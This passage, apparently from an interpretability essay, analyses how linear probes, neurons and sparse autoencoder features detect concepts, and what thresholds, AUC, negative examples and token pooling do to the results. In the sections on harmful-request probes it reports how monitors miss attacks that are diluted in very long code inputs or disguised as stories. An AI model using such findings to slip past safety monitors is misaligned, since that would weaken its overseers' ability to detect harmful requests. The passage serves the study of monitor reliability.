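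Applied to the example with normal curves, these rules give very different detectors:

| Rule | Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose rule (Goel and colleagues) | 0.69 | 90% | 25% |
| Default rule (Goel and colleagues) | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| Weights of 50 and 5 (Kramár and colleagues) | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% |
| Conservative rule (Goel and colleagues) | 2.33 | 37% | 1.0% |
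| Fewest mistakes at a base rate of 1% | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% |

The loose rule multiplies a probability rather than a raw score, so its row assumes the researcher first converts scores to probabilities, treating the classes as equally common. Swapping the two weights in the Gemini rule would lower the threshold from 2.15 to −0.15. The detector would then respond to 98% of the texts with the concept and 56% of those without it.

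Kramár and colleagues also tested systems with two thresholds. The probe's score determines the classification when it is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and a language model classifies the prompts in between. Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlapped for most settings. This design is sensible for monitoring, but anyone using it to identify the represented concept would have to decide how to treat the texts in the middle, which the probe neither accepts nor rejects.

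### Moving a probe to another model or dataset

A threshold that works well in one setting may fail in another, even if the detector separates the cases equally well in both. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, studied four base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants. Each has two successors, the developer's own chat model and a "distilled" model that DeepSeek trained further on 800,000 texts curated with its R1 reasoning model.

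Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on the base models using XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?", and most of the unsafe ones use the same words in harmful requests. The 18 types of prompt formed eight groups, each combining safe types with their unsafe counterparts. Tsatsos trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, repeating this until each group had been tested once, and then applied each base model's probe unchanged to the successors.

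A second test used 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 harmless ones that sound harmful, all from OR-Bench, which none of the probes had trained on. Tsatsos added 500 ordinary instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on XSTest, base model | 0.878 | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.931 |
| Change on distilled model | −0.003 | −0.011 | +0.003 | +0.010 |
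| Change on chat model | −0.006 | +0.017 | +0.027 | +0.006 |
| AUC on OR-Bench, base model | 0.747 | 0.669 | 0.702 | 0.840 |
| Change on distilled model | −0.010 | +0.042 | +0.011 | −0.015 |
| Change on chat model | +0.016 | +0.024 | +0.053 | +0.011 |
| Toxic prompts flagged | 67% | 59% | 70% | 81% |
| Harmless but alarming prompts flagged | 29% | 35% | 42% | 29% |
| Ordinary instructions flagged | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |

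The last three rows are for the base models at a threshold of zero, where the probe considers "safe" and "unsafe" equally likely.

Moving to another model barely changed the AUC. Tsatsos calls the results similar rather than equivalent, because the uncertainty intervals on XSTest allow a loss of up to 0.045 for one of the distilled models. Moving to another dataset, OR-Bench, lowered the AUC much more, by 0.09 to 0.24. A text-only classifier also did worse on OR-Bench, but the probes lost more, though for Llama the difference between the two was only 0.03. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to the appearance of harm. The labels came from OR-Bench's moderation process, so some of the supposed false alarms may be prompts that other people would call harmful.

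The threshold transferred badly in both directions. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming prompts on the distilled models, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models, although the AUC hardly changed. The example with normal curves shows how this can happen. Raising every score by 1 doesn't change the order of the texts or the AUC, but at a threshold of 2 it increases the false-alarm rate from 2.3% to 16%.

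Tsatsos also tried the threshold that catches 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The threshold of zero caught more, so this one must be above zero, which is surprisingly high for a threshold that should miss only a tenth of the unsafe prompts. A likely explanation is that Tsatsos set it using the same 450 prompts that had trained the probe. A probe with thousands of weights can give its training prompts extreme scores, so part of the drop may come from testing on new prompts rather than from differences between the two datasets.

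To measure how much the activations had changed, Tsatsos subtracted each model's average activation for safe prompts from its average for unsafe ones. This "safety direction" had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors. If the two classes form round clouds and the direction rotates by an angle θ, an unchanged probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation, or 87% for a rotation of 30°. The probes kept 88% to 98% on the distilled models, slightly more than their rotations predicted, possibly because some of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it cannot affect the score.

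A rotation of this size has little effect on AUC. When the two distributions have equal spreads, as in the example, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. A d′ of 2 gives an AUC of 0.92, and a 30° rotation lowers the AUC only to 0.89. A stable AUC is therefore weak evidence that two models use the same direction for a concept. Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and they rotated by comparable amounts under distillation.

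### Two ways to fit a direction

Tsatsos used two fitting methods, one for the safety direction and another for the probes. The safety direction is a difference of means:

w = m₊ − m₋

where m₊ is the average activation with the concept and m₋ the average without it. The probes used logistic regression, which converts each score into a probability p and looks for the w and b that minimise

Σ −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ|w|², with p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

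Here y is the label, 1 or 0, and the sum runs over the training texts. The first part is large when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The second part penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The two methods can disagree even with unlimited data. Suppose that each activation has only two entries, each with a spread of 1. The first is the score from the example with normal curves, which averages 0 for text without the concept and 2 for text with it. The second averages 0 in both cases. The random variation in the two entries has a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because the length of the text affects both.

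The difference of means is (2, 0), so it uses only the first entry, and its AUC is 0.92. Logistic regression with a negligible penalty finds a direction proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39° away. Subtracting 0.8 times the second entry removes most of the shared variation, so the spread falls from 1 to 0.6 while the averages stay 2 apart. This raises d′ to 3.3 and the AUC to 0.99. For example, the difference of means wrongly ranks a text without the concept at (1.5, 1.5) above a text with it at (1, −1), whereas logistic regression ranks them correctly, with scores of 0.3 and 1.8.

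The concept has no effect on the second entry, which the probe uses only to cancel variation in the first, but a researcher who looked at the logistic weights might conclude that the concept lowers it. The difference of means shows how activations with the concept differ on average, while the logistic direction is better for telling the two kinds of text apart. Neither is clearly the concept's direction. As the penalty λ increases, the logistic direction turns towards the difference of means, so a default setting in a software package can determine where the "concept direction" points.

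Tsatsos's results show that probes with quite different weights can perform almost equally well. For the four distilled models, the angle between the base model's probe and a probe trained on the distilled model was 39° to 48°, but the AUCs of the two probes on XSTest differed by only 0.006 to 0.033. Tsatsos warns that the angles may exaggerate the disagreement, because probes with penalised weights can differ even if the underlying directions agree. The measured angle also depends on scaling. Without rescaling, the cosine between the two safety directions for one pair of models ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts Tsatsos left out, because a few entries with very large values dominated the cosine.

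### Negative examples

The choice of negatives, the texts that lack the concept, affects both the probe's direction and its reported performance. In a hypothetical network, one entry of the activation is 1 if a request is about cybersecurity and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 if the request is malicious and 0 otherwise. Attacks are at (1, 1), ordinary requests at (0, 0), and harmless cybersecurity questions at (1, 0). If ordinary requests are the only negatives, the difference of means is (1, 1), so a harmless cybersecurity question scores halfway between an ordinary request and an attack. If harmless cybersecurity questions are the only negatives, the direction is (0, 1), and the topic no longer affects the score. With equal numbers of both, the direction is (0.5, 1).

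The three probes detect different things, even though the network and the attacks are the same each time. Kramár and colleagues included hard negatives in training for this reason. One hard negative asks for an explanation of how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. The probe they selected for further tests still flagged 6.7% of the short hard negatives in the test set, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short requests.

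Training a probe on one kind of hard negative may not help it with another. XSTest consists largely of matched pairs that share alarming words, yet the probes that Tsatsos trained on it still flagged about a third of the harmless but alarming prompts from OR-Bench. When Tsatsos compared OR-Bench's toxic prompts with those harmless ones, the Llama probe had an AUC of 0.669. Tsatsos also compared the same toxic prompts with ordinary instructions, and every probe then had an AUC between 0.944 and 0.998. Taken alone, the first result would suggest that the Llama probe had found very little, and the second that it was an excellent detector of harmful requests.

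### Layers and tokens

Researchers often try every layer and report the best one. This inflates the result if they use the same data to choose the layer and to evaluate it. Suppose that 32 layers all have a true AUC of 0.80, and that each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the 32 measurements will on average be about 0.86. In practice the effect is smaller, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and their errors are therefore not independent. Tsatsos avoided this inflation by using only the seven training groups to choose the layer.

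The best layer under that procedure also depended on which group Tsatsos left out, ranging from layer 12 to layer 23 (of 32) in Llama-3.1-8B and from layer 27 to layer 45 in Qwen2.5-14B. Fixing one layer for each model made little difference to the AUC. Many layers support almost equally good probes, so this evidence falls well short of showing that a model represents harmfulness at a particular layer. The layer can matter greatly for other concepts, as it did for the truth probes that failed on negated statements in early layers but succeeded in later ones.

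The best layer also depends on which tokens the probe reads. Goel and colleagues compared the activation at the last token with the average over all tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer was 15 with the last token and 31 with the average in one of their later analyses. The AUCs were almost the same, at 0.993 and 0.997.

The two ways of reading the text differ most before the first layer. Unlike the last token's starting vector, the average of all the starting vectors contains information about the earlier text. For a linear probe on that average, the score is

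w·(e₁ + … + e_T)/T = (w·e₁ + … + w·e_T)/T

where e₁ to e_T are the starting vectors of the T tokens. Each word has a fixed score and the probe averages them, so it is a word-count classifier with the words' scores restricted to what w can produce. If such a probe succeeds, it owes nothing to the model's attention modules or MLPs. Averaging over tokens in later layers doesn't have this exact equivalence, but it still gives the probe direct access to every word's position in the activations.

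As a compromise, Tsatsos averaged activations over the last 8 tokens of the prompt, and did not tune that number. The network does not compute such an average at any token, however many tokens are included. Attention modules also combine tokens, but with their own weights. The average may therefore be convenient to measure without being the vehicle of any representation in the network.

### Long inputs

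How a probe combines token scores matters most when a short relevant passage sits in a very long text. Suppose a probe gives each of the 1,000 tokens in an attack a score of 5 and every other token a score of −1. The average for the attack alone is 5. If somebody hides the attack in 900,000 tokens of harmless code, the average drops to −0.99, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone.

Max-pooling, which keeps only the highest score, solves this problem and creates another. Suppose that a detector has a false-alarm rate of 1% on each window of text, and that a harmless document contains 402 windows with independent scores. Max-pooling flags the document if any window exceeds the threshold, so the probability of a false alarm is

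1 − 0.99⁴⁰² ≈ 0.98

If each window has a 1% false-alarm rate and the windows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a document passes 50% after 69 windows. Real windows from one document are not independent, so the chance rises less. To bring the rate for the whole document back to 1%, the rate for each window would have to be 0.0025%. In the example with normal curves, this means raising the threshold from 2.33 to 4.06, which reduces the chance of detecting the concept in a single window that contains it from 37% to 2%.

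Kramár and colleagues set every threshold on short inputs and found both kinds of failure. Their long harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens of code and related requests. They made long attacks by inserting malicious requests at the start, at the end or before the last block of code.

| Probe | How it combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
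| Linear | Average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear | Highest value of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | Learned weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | Learned weighted average | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | Sum of 20 separate maxima | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention with rolling windows | Highest weighted average of 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

All the probes except the linear ones first pass each activation through an MLP. An attention probe then calculates a value v and a weight α for each token, and takes the weighted average of the values. A MultiMax probe has several sets of values, called heads, and adds up the highest value from each.

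The last probe in the table combines both ideas. For the ten tokens ending at position t, it computes

v̄_t = Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j

and its final score is the highest v̄_t in the text. A large amount of harmless code can't dilute an attack, because each average covers only ten tokens. One stray token is also less likely to cause a false alarm, since nine others usually share the average with it. Kramár and colleagues selected this probe for their further experiments, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses to monitor Gemini. It still missed 42% of the attacks that another language model had disguised as part of a story.

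Training on long inputs also solved the problem for the ordinary attention probe, but took 22 times as much compute. A researcher who had trained the probe only on short inputs might have concluded from the 88% of attacks it missed that Gemini loses track of malicious requests in long texts. The other probes' results show that this would have been wrong, since the activations contained enough information to find nearly all the attacks.

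Random variation in training affected test error much less than the probe's design did. Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points. Choosing the best of the 100 runs on the validation set typically reduced the weighted test error by 0.003. A typical run of the linear probe with averaging had an error of 0.064, compared with 0.025 for a typical run of the best design.

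### Does AUC avoid the problem?

On the evidential reading, AUC has the advantage of requiring no threshold. Tsatsos's probes ranked prompts about equally well on the base and distilled models, but false-alarm rates alone could have suggested that distillation had damaged the representation. AUC still depends on the researcher's choice of negative examples, as the ordinary instructions and alarming prompts showed, and on how the probe combines tokens.

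The example with 402 windows shows how large the second effect can be. The detector's AUC for a single window is 0.92. Under the same assumptions, when the same detector is used to distinguish documents with the concept in one window from documents without it, the AUC is about 0.57 with max-pooling and about 0.53 with averaging. Neither figure would be convincing evidence that the detector had found something.

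Detectors with the same AUC can also differ in ways that matter when the concept is rare. Suppose a detector scores 84% of the texts with the concept above every text without it, and ranks the remaining 16% at random. Its AUC is 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.92, the same as in the example with normal curves. But it can have a hit rate of 84% with no false alarms, whereas the detector in that example had a hit rate of only 16% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The first pattern might mean that the network marks most instances of the concept unmistakably and the rest not at all, while the second suggests a weaker signal in every instance.

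AUC doesn't help much on the constitutive reading, because it measures agreement with labels the researcher has already chosen and doesn't pick out a set of inputs. A defender of this reading could drop the set and say that the detector's ranking defines a concept that comes in degrees, which suits concepts like furriness. The threshold would then be irrelevant. But the difference of means and logistic regression ranked the texts at (1, −1) and (1.5, 1.5) in opposite orders, so the defender would still have to say which fitting method, penalty and set of negatives gives the ranking that defines the concept, and the network's activations don't determine that choice.

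## Do neurons and features found without labels avoid the problem?

A linear probe's direction depends on the researcher's labels, fitting method and negative examples, but a neuron's response doesn't, because its weights come from the network's own training. Researchers do make choices when they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but they don't specify which concepts it should find. Neurons and SAE features also have a built-in cut-off, so they might seem to pick out a set of inputs without a researcher's help.

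Someone still has to name a neuron or SAE feature by examining what it responds to and deciding that it detects, say, aeroplanes or harmful requests. Labels, thresholds and datasets matter again at that stage.

### Naming a neuron by overlap

Network Dissection, the method that found the "airplane" neuron in a scene classifier, works on image networks, where a neuron computes a separate output for each part of a picture. It compares these outputs with pictures in which people have outlined objects, colours and other concepts. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, describe the procedure roughly as follows:

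1. Find the cut-off that only the top 0.5% of the neuron's outputs exceed, counting every position in every picture.
2. In each picture x, mark the set of positions M(x) where the output exceeds the cut-off.
3. Compare these with S(x, C), the positions that people labelled with the concept C, and choose the concept with the greatest overlap.

The measure of overlap is "intersection over union":

IoU(C) = Σ |M(x) ∩ S(x, C)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ S(x, C)|

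This is the number of positions in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them, with both numbers totaled over all the pictures.

Suppose the pictures contain 1,000,000 positions, of which people labelled 8,000 as aeroplane and 200,000 as sky. The cut-off keeps the 5,000 positions with the strongest outputs, of which 2,000 are on aeroplanes and 3,000 on sky. The IoU is 2,000/11,000, or 0.18, for "aeroplane" and 3,000/202,000, or 0.015, for "sky". The method therefore names this an aeroplane neuron, although most of its strongest outputs fall on sky. If we lower the cut-off to keep the top 20% of positions, they might include all 8,000 on aeroplanes and 150,000 on sky. The IoU would then be 0.04 for "aeroplane" and 0.6 for "sky", so the method would name it a sky neuron.

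Real overlaps are usually small. When La Rosa and colleagues applied the method to ResNet18, an image network, the winning concept had an average IoU of 0.05. On average, the concept was present at 14% of the positions where the neuron's output was above the cut-off, and those positions covered 15% of the concept's labelled area. These figures correspond to precision and hit rate, and both would be poor for a probe. The low hit rate is partly unavoidable, since the top 0.5% of positions can't cover much of a concept that fills a large part of many pictures.

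A later method, Compositional Explanations, names neurons with logical formulas such as "Black OR Blue OR Sky". This raised the average IoU to 0.08, but La Rosa and colleagues note that longer formulas can raise the score artificially. Fodor's argument relied on the same effect, since a state always correlates at least as well with "horse or cow at dusk" as with "horse". Researchers usually limit formulas to three concepts by convention, not because of anything in the network.

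### What a name depends on

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that most naming methods solve the same problem:

name = the concept c in the list L with the highest sim(f, c; D)

Here f is the detector, D is the collection of inputs used to test it, and sim is a measure of similarity such as IoU, accuracy or AUC. The formula applies to neurons, SAE features and linear probes. A researcher has to choose the list, the measure and the collection.

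Yan and colleagues prove a bound on the error that comes from testing only n inputs. If the measure is accuracy and the list contains |L| concepts, then with probability at least 1 − δ every estimate is within

r = √[ ln(2|L|/δ) / 2n ]

of its true value, so the chosen concept is at most 2r worse than the best one on the list. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 pictures and δ = 5%, r is about 0.023. For AUC, n is multiplied by ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of pictures that contain the concept. If only one picture in 1,000 does, r grows to 0.73, which is useless for a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Names for rare concepts are therefore the least certain if the researcher uses AUC.

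Switching to accuracy doesn't solve this. In one of their simulations, a neuron responds to 5% of inputs, including 90% of the few that contain a rare concept. That concept is the right name for the neuron, but its accuracy is 95.08%, barely higher than the 95% that a concept that never occurs in the collection would score.

The bound also does not cover concepts missing from the list. Yan and colleagues imagine a neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to represent cloudy patches in the lung but responds to one hospital's markings. If the list does not include those markings, using more X-rays will not produce the right name.

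As a partial remedy, they draw 100 new collections at random from the original, name the neuron separately on each, and report a set of names that accounts for at least 95 of the 100 results. This is more honest than reporting a single name with unjustified confidence. But if every X-ray with cloudy patches in the original collection also has the markings, the same is true in all 100 new ones.

### One neuron at different levels of output

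La Rosa and colleagues suspected that the top 0.5% of outputs gives only a partial view of a neuron. They divided each neuron's non-zero outputs into five ranges and labeled each range separately, using formulas of up to three concepts. One neuron in ResNet18 responded to streets across the ranges, in increasingly specific settings as its output rose. Another had labels as unrelated as windmill, closet and amusement park.

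La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that about 85% had unrelated concepts among their labels. An earlier study of only the highest outputs found 31%. La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that their judgement is subjective. Labelling five ranges of output instead of one also gives a neuron more chances to receive an unrelated label. Still, the size of the difference suggests that a label based on the top 0.5% of outputs often fails to describe the rest of a neuron's behaviour.

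The names given to low outputs may be meaningless. In the lowest range, 93% of the neurons had labels such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and the method gave labels of this kind to every range in untrained networks, so it seems to produce them when there is nothing to find. But the top three ranges had almost no such labels, so random outputs can't explain why the names vary there. Removing the outputs in any one of these three ranges also changed the network's prediction about as often as removing the top 0.5%.

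Low outputs can matter even if a neuron keeps the same name throughout. Many networks replace a neuron's negative outputs with zero, a step called ReLU, which makes zero the obvious built-in cut-off. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, tested what happens at this cut-off and at higher ones. They named neurons in a scene classifier and measured how often each responded to pictures from Google Images with and without the named concept. One neuron labelled "building" had an output above zero for 89.0% of pictures of buildings, but its false-alarm rate was also high:

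| Cut-off, as a share of the neuron's highest output | Other pictures that set off the neuron | Other pictures that set off both this neuron and a second "building" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.3% | 43.4% |
| 20% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| 40% | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| 60% | 2.3% | 0.2% |

At the built-in cut-off, the neuron is only 1.2 times as likely to respond to a picture with a building as to one without. If a tenth of all pictures showed buildings, a response would raise the probability of a building from 10% to 12%. Dalal and colleagues give the hit rate only for a cut-off of zero, so we don't know how many buildings the neuron misses at higher cut-offs.

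They propose to report the false-alarm rate as an "error margin" next to each name. For a neuron labelled "buffet", the rate was 12.4% at a cut-off of 20%, and they suggest that at most about 12.4% of its detections would therefore be wrong. This confuses the false-alarm rate with the share of responses that are false. The neuron's hit rate was 83.6% at a cut-off of zero, so it can't be higher at 20%. If 1% of pictures show a buffet, at least 93.6% of the responses will be wrong.

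Reading several neurons together is more promising. One "skyscraper" neuron responded to 99.4% of skyscrapers and 54.9% of other pictures. Four such neurons responded together to 80.6% of skyscrapers and 13.1% of other pictures. The group was therefore about 6 times as likely to respond to a skyscraper as to another picture, compared with 1.8 times for the single neuron. This fits the common view that networks spread information about a concept over many neurons. But the researcher must also choose which neurons to group. 64 neurons can form 2⁶⁴ groups, and Dalal and colleagues considered only groups with related names.

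### How an SAE works

If concepts are spread over many neurons, directions may be better detectors than single neurons. An SAE has two parts. The encoder calculates a score for each of m features from an activation h, and a cut-off σ turns most of these scores into zeros:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the directions d₁ to d_m in proportion to the scores that remain:

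ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + b_dec

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises solutions with many active features, and λ controls the balance between the two. The number of features m is usually much larger than the number of dimensions. For example, one SAE discussed below has 73,728 features, about 160 of which are active at a time, for activations with 2,304 dimensions.

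An SAE feature's encoder weights determine when it responds, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction. The network itself computes neither the feature's score nor the reconstruction, so in this respect the feature is more like a probe than like a neuron.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, list the main kinds of cut-off. The oldest SAEs use ReLU, so a feature is active whenever its score is above zero. In a JumpReLU SAE, each feature has its own learned threshold. A TopK SAE keeps only the k highest scores on each input. BatchTopK applies a similar rule to a whole batch of inputs during training, then switches to one fixed threshold for all features. The same scores can therefore produce different sets of active features:

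| Feature | Score | ReLU | JumpReLU | TopK with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | Active | Active (threshold 1.0) | Active |
| B | 2.0 | Active | Inactive (threshold 2.5) | Active |
| C | 1.9 | Active | Active (threshold 1.0) | Inactive |
| D | 0.4 | Active | Active (threshold 0.2) | Inactive |

If a small change to the text raises C's score to 2.1, the TopK rule turns B off, even though B's score has not changed. A TopK feature for dogs would therefore respond to a mention of a dog only if fewer than k other features had higher scores.

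Building these cut-offs into the SAE doesn't make them the network's own. A neuron's cut-off might reflect how different errors affected the network during training. In an SAE, by contrast, the researcher picks k directly, and training sets the JumpReLU thresholds to balance reconstruction error against the number of active features, regardless of how the network uses the information.

### Naming a feature from its strongest examples

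Researchers usually name an SAE feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Since an SAE can have a million features, they often give this job to a language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical version of this method in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They showed GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of a feature's strongest examples and asked for a short description. They then gave a second copy of the model the description and 100 texts, half of which activated the feature, and asked it to predict which ones did. The feature's interpretability score is the share of texts the second copy classified correctly.

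This score can be high even if the feature misses most cases of the concept. Suppose 1% of texts are about dogs, and a feature responds to a fifth of these and to nothing else. All 50 texts that activate it are about dogs, so "dogs" is a good description of them. The other 50 are random texts that don't activate it, and on average 0.4 of them are about dogs. The expected interpretability score is 99.6%, although the hit rate is 20%.

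Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test for such misses. They measure a feature's sensitivity, the probability that it responds to texts like those that activate it:

1. Collect 15 short texts that activate the feature, mostly the ones that activate it most strongly.
2. Show them to GPT-4.1-mini and ask for 10 new texts of the same kind, without giving any description of the feature.
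3. Count how many of the 10 activate the feature.

The test leaves out the feature's description because a feature could otherwise fail only because its description was bad. In early trials, adding automatic descriptions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

Tian and colleagues applied the test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

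To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, people compared 62 that had not activated a feature with the feature's real examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 "indistinguishable" from the real examples, close to the 83% for texts that had activated the feature, and only one "unrelated".

The 82 features are about 6% of the interpretable ones, and some may have scored low by chance. With 10 texts per feature, a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, assuming the texts are independent. The 23 lowest scores are very unlikely to have arisen this way. However, the test excluded nearly 80% of the features sampled, because they were too rare or often failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour simpler features, so the true share of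 insensitive features could be higher.

On the constitutive reading, a feature for "harmful requests" that responds to only half of them represents some narrower concept that nobody has described. On the evidential reading, the feature's failure to respond is weak evidence about whether a request is harmful. Either way, a researcher who studied the feature would learn how the model processes some harmful requests and could easily mistake this for how it processes all of them.

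### Feature absorption

One cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, which results from the preference for few active features. In an example that Tian and colleagues take from Chanin and colleagues, a general feature for mathematics fails to respond when a more specific one for algebra is active.

Suppose a network adds a direction m to its activations for every mathematical text, and also adds a direction a if the text is about algebra. An SAE could learn m and a, in which case an algebra text would need two active features and any other mathematical text would need one. It could instead learn m and m + a. An algebra text would then need only the m + a feature, and the reconstruction would be just as good. If half of the mathematical texts are about algebra, the second option reduces the average number of active features per mathematical text from 1.5 to 1, so training favours it.

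The result is a "mathematics" feature that never responds to algebra. All of its strongest examples are mathematical, so its name looks right, but its hit rate is 50%. The error comes entirely from the SAE, because the network adds m to both kinds of text, and a linear probe trained on a mixture of mathematical and other texts could find m. A researcher who relied on the SAE feature might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't treat algebra as mathematics.

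### More active features, less reliable ones

A TopK SAE reconstructs activations better if k is larger, but its rare features may then become less reliable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs of three sizes on GPT-2, each with three values of k. They then paraphrased texts and checked whether the features that were active on the original stayed active. Rare features, which they define as those active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, dropped out more often as k increased:

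| k | Sensitivity of rare features | Inputs with a very small gap at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

In the largest SAE, reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as k rose from 32 to 128. A researcher who judged SAEs only by reconstruction would choose the one with the least reliable rare features. Common features remained much more stable than rare ones.

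The cause seems to be near-ties at the cut-off. The right-hand column gives the share of inputs on which the last feature selected and the first one rejected have almost equal scores, so that a slight change in wording can reverse their order. In one example, the feature ranked last of the 128 selected fell to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's meaning. Across all active features, those closest to the cut-off dropped out 94.1% of the time and those farthest from it 0.6%.

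Some rare features may track particular words that the paraphrase removed, so a dropped feature does not always mean that the SAE has failed. Huang and colleagues also measured sensitivity on activations averaged over all of a text's tokens, although they had trained the original SAEs on single tokens, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary use.

Tian and colleagues' results don't entirely agree either. They found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs got larger, whereas Huang and colleagues found almost no effect of size. Tian and colleagues also found that sensitivity rose slightly with the number of active features in the Gemma SAEs. But the Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU, so their features don't compete for a fixed number of places, and the smallest has five times as many features as the largest GPT-2 SAE. The harm from a larger k may be specific to TopK.

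Huang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem. Forcing a wider gap at the cut-off quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare features even less sensitive. A training penalty worked better. It applies when a feature active on the original text doesn't score clearly above the features just below the cut-off on the paraphrase. On new texts, the penalty raised the sensitivity of rare features in the GPT-2 SAE from 0.467 to 0.555 with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, but these features still dropped out in almost half of the cases. Sensitivity rose by only 1.7 percentage points on a Qwen model, where it was already 0.929, and didn't improve on Gemma 2 9B.

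### Random directions as a baseline

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether SAEs find the network's concepts at all. They first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and summed about 20 of them to make each activation. Some directions occurred much more often than others, as concepts do in real text. Four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 features, all explained 71% of the variance in these activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them very common ones. The fourth, the TopK SAE, recovered 43%.

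A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. Unlike real concepts, the artificial directions occurred independently of one another, but Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would be harder.

Nobody knows the right answer for a real language model, so they compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values. In one version the decoder directions were frozen, in another they could move only slightly (the "soft-frozen" decoder), and in a third the encoder directions were frozen. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B:

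| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Accuracy of a probe on the best single feature | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Accuracy of a probe on the best five features | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Success at editing facts | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The editing test transfers feature values from one word to another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating its inhabitants as French speakers. The soft-frozen SAE had a mean interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, and that these measures can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

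No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. Across 30 comparisons covering different models, layers and kinds of SAE, the trained version was significantly better at reconstruction in every one, at single-feature probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

The soft-frozen directions are also less random than they sound. Each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. If r is the starting direction and c is the direction of a real concept, perpendicular to r, then 0.8r + 0.6c is allowed and has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can still move a direction much closer to a concept than chance would. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with the concept. Editing success then fell to 0.681. Single-feature probing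 fell to 0.637, still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for the detector-response criterion, because the encoder determines when a feature responds. The other two versions have trained encoders, so their features are trained detectors attached to random or partly random outputs. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, which suggests that training does make features much easier to name.

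Even so, 30% is a lot for detectors with random directions. For almost any common topic, some of the 73,728 detectors will respond mainly to texts about it. A researcher who searches an SAE for a feature that matches a concept should therefore expect to find a partial match by chance, and needs to show that the match is better than the best one found among random directions.

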